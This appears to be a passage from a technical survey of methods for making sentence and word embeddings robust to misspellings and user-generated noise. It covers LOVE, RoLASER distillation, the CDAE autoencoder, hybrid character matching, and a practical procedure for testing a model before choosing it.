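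Chen and colleagues used hard negatives at the level of words to train LOVE, a small model that learns to give a misspelled word nearly the same starting vector as the correct one. Each training batch includes three words with similar spellings but different meanings, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". When BERT's tokenizer would split a word into pieces, LOVE supplies a single vector instead. LOVE raised the scores of BERT and FastText, an older set of word vectors, by 1.4 to 6.8 points on noisy text without lowering them on clean text. The same idea would work for whole sentences, with negations and changed numbers as the hard negatives.

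### Learning from a frozen teacher

Another approach gives the noisy text a fixed target. A frozen teacher model embeds the clean text x, and a student model learns to produce the same vector from the noisy text x′:

$$\mathcal L=\big\|f_{\text{student}}(x')-f_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big\|^2$$

This loss has no term that pushes the vectors of different texts apart. If one model produced both vectors and could change both, it could minimize the loss by giving every text the same vector. The frozen teacher prevents this because its vectors for different texts already differ. The student therefore learns the teacher's sensitivity to meaning, along with its failure to separate some texts that differ in meaning.

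Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden applied this method to the language of social media in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024). They used LASER, a multilingual sentence-embedding model, as the teacher. To create training data, they applied 12 kinds of edit to two million English sentences from the web, including slang, abbreviations, keyboard typos, missing spaces and digits in place of letters. About 28% of the sentences remained unchanged, so the student models were also trained on clean text. One student, RoLASER, used subword tokens, and the other, c-RoLASER, used characters.

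The researchers tested the models by using them to match each non-standard sentence with its standard version. The table shows the percentage of wrong matches. For the artificial edits, the candidates also included sentences with a changed number, name or causal relation, which made the pool about 44 times as large.

| Non-standard text | LASER | RoLASER | c-RoLASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tweets | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
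| Real Reddit posts | 4.06 | 2.34 | 3.80 |
| Artificial: mixed edits | 13.17 | 1.22 | 15.74 |
| Artificial: digits for letters | 68.60 | 3.03 | 12.56 |
| Artificial: keyboard typos | 19.60 | 7.09 | 13.49 |
| Artificial: contractions, such as "I'm" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 12.94 |

The abstract's claim of up to twofold better scores on natural text comes from the tweets, where wrong matches fell from two to one out of 1,967. The Reddit result is better evidence, with errors falling from 78 to 45. The gains on artificial text were much larger, but the student had been trained on the same kinds of edit.

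RoLASER remained sensitive to changes in numbers and names. On mixed edits, it nearly always ranked the right sentence above the altered ones. But the test on real posts had no altered sentences among the candidates, so none of these tests combines natural noise with changes of meaning. The method also cannot resolve ambiguous slang. "Smh" can stand for "shaking my head" or "so much hate", and the training pulls it towards both.

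On clean text, the cost was small. The STS score went from 69.8 to 69.6, and scores on three tasks with tweets rose slightly.

c-RoLASER is a warning against judging a remedy by drift. On the Reddit posts, its average drift was 0.05, lower than RoLASER's 0.06 and LASER's 0.09, yet it made many more errors than RoLASER. Nishimwe and colleagues attribute this to its clean vectors, which stayed much farther from the teacher's (an average cosine distance of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for RoLASER).

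When a student model stays close to its teacher, the two models' vectors can be used together. In a translation test, RoLASER embedded the English sentences while LASER embedded the other languages, and the two sets of vectors still matched. A search system could in principle use the student for new queries and keep the document vectors it already has. In later work, Magomere and colleagues compared RoLASER with their own distillation method for edited claims, and the research on scanned text used contrastive pairs instead of a teacher.

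### Refining the vectors of a frozen model

In 2026, Heydari and colleagues introduced the contrastive denoising autoencoder (CDAE), a small network trained on the output of an unchanged embedding model. Its encoder compresses BERT's 768-number embedding to 128 numbers, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original embedding from them.

A program alters 70% of the content words in each sentence by replacing them with synonyms, masking them or deleting them. A contrastive loss pulls the compressed vectors of the original and altered sentences together. A second loss, given equal weight, trains the decoder to reconstruct BERT's vector for the original sentence from either version. The training can run on a laptop's graphics processor.

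Heydari and colleagues tested CDAE with the same three edits at nine levels, changing from 10% to 90% of the content words. The table shows how often the correct original ranked first among 3,000 original sentences.

| Model and strength | Synonyms | Masked | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAE, 10% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| CDAE, 50% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 87.7% |
| CDAE, 90% | 90.8% | 65.9% | 47.1% |
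| SimCSE, 90% | 84% | 16% | 13% |

BERT and Sentence-BERT were the other two baselines. With 90% of the content words replaced by synonyms, Sentence-BERT recovered about 67% of the sentences. BERT dates from 2018, Sentence-BERT from 2019 and SimCSE from 2021, so the results do not show whether CDAE would improve a current embedding model.

CDAE's advantage is largest when sentences are heavily changed, which is where it is least useful. With light changes, which resemble real rewording, every model recovered nearly all the sentences. The sentences average nine words, so deleting 90% of the content words leaves little more than "a", "in" and "with". A correct match after that much deletion probably depends more on the pattern of small words than on the meaning.

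The training also carries a clear risk of making the network insensitive to changes in meaning, because it teaches it that a sentence still matches its original after losing most of its nouns and verbs. The contrastive loss pushes the shortened sentence away only from the other sentences in the batch, which mostly describe different scenes. Deletion could also remove a "not", since the tagging software normally classes it as an adverb and adverbs count as content words. Heydari and colleagues did not test typos, meaning-changing edits or any task such as search or STS, so it remains unknown how well CDAE transfers, how much it harms performance on clean text and how sensitive it is to changes in meaning.

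### Combining embeddings with other methods

A search system can also compensate for its embedding model's weaknesses by matching short runs of characters. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) illustrates this with place names. An embedding model can place "OKC" near "Oklahoma City", but it may place the typo "Montegomery" far from "Montgomery". Matching three-letter runs can catch the typo, because the two spellings share six of their eleven distinct runs, but it misses "OKC", which shares none with "Oklahoma City".

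The study takes the 30 best candidates each from embeddings and character matching, removes duplicates and has a reranker choose among the remaining 60 or fewer. Taking 60 candidates from the embeddings alone gave the same average accuracy but missed more of the true matches for short names. With only 30 candidates from the embeddings, accuracy fell on every test with names. Character matching therefore adds little for ordinary text but helps with names, where it finds the missing candidates with less computation than a longer list of embedding results would need.

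This remedy does not depend on any particular training noise and leaves the embeddings of clean text unchanged, but it requires a second index and extra computation for the reranker. Matching runs of letters does not by itself capture differences in meaning, since a sentence and its negation share almost all of them. The reranker has to tell the two apart, and the one in Magomere and colleagues' study handled negation badly.

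A system can use a dual encoder trained on misspelled questions and also rewrite edited claims, two remedies covered under search. Each combination of remedies needs its own test, because a corrector may remove the noise that the model learned to handle.

### Testing a model before choosing it

Someone choosing a model can run a useful test in a few days:

1. Sample several hundred real inputs from the intended use, with their natural errors, and mark the right results. Have a person correct a copy of each damaged text. With 400 queries and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points.
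2. Apply the changes that the system will meet, at the rate found in the sample. Include at least one kind of noise that the model's developers did not use in training. Typo software such as MulTypo, from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2026), covers several languages, and each needs its own result. Separate short queries from long ones too, because, as Li and colleagues point out, the same edit affects a short query more.
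3. Add meaning-changing controls, such as a negation, a different number or a swapped name, and have a person check them. Count how often the model places the noisy copy closer to the original than the changed version. Decide beforehand whether the task needs this separation, since a search for fact-checks may not.
4. Report the clean score, the score for each kind of change and the control result separately, along with the cost of running the system.

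Invented results for two models show why the figures should stay separate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Search score, clean queries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Search score, misspelled queries | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Noisy copy closer than a copy with a changed number | 88% | 61% |

Model B is better for a shop whose customers often misspell product names. A hospital that has to distinguish a 5 mg dose from a 50 mg dose would do better with Model A, and could try adding character matching to recover the misspelled queries. Averaging the two search scores would hide this difference, because both models would get 0.68.
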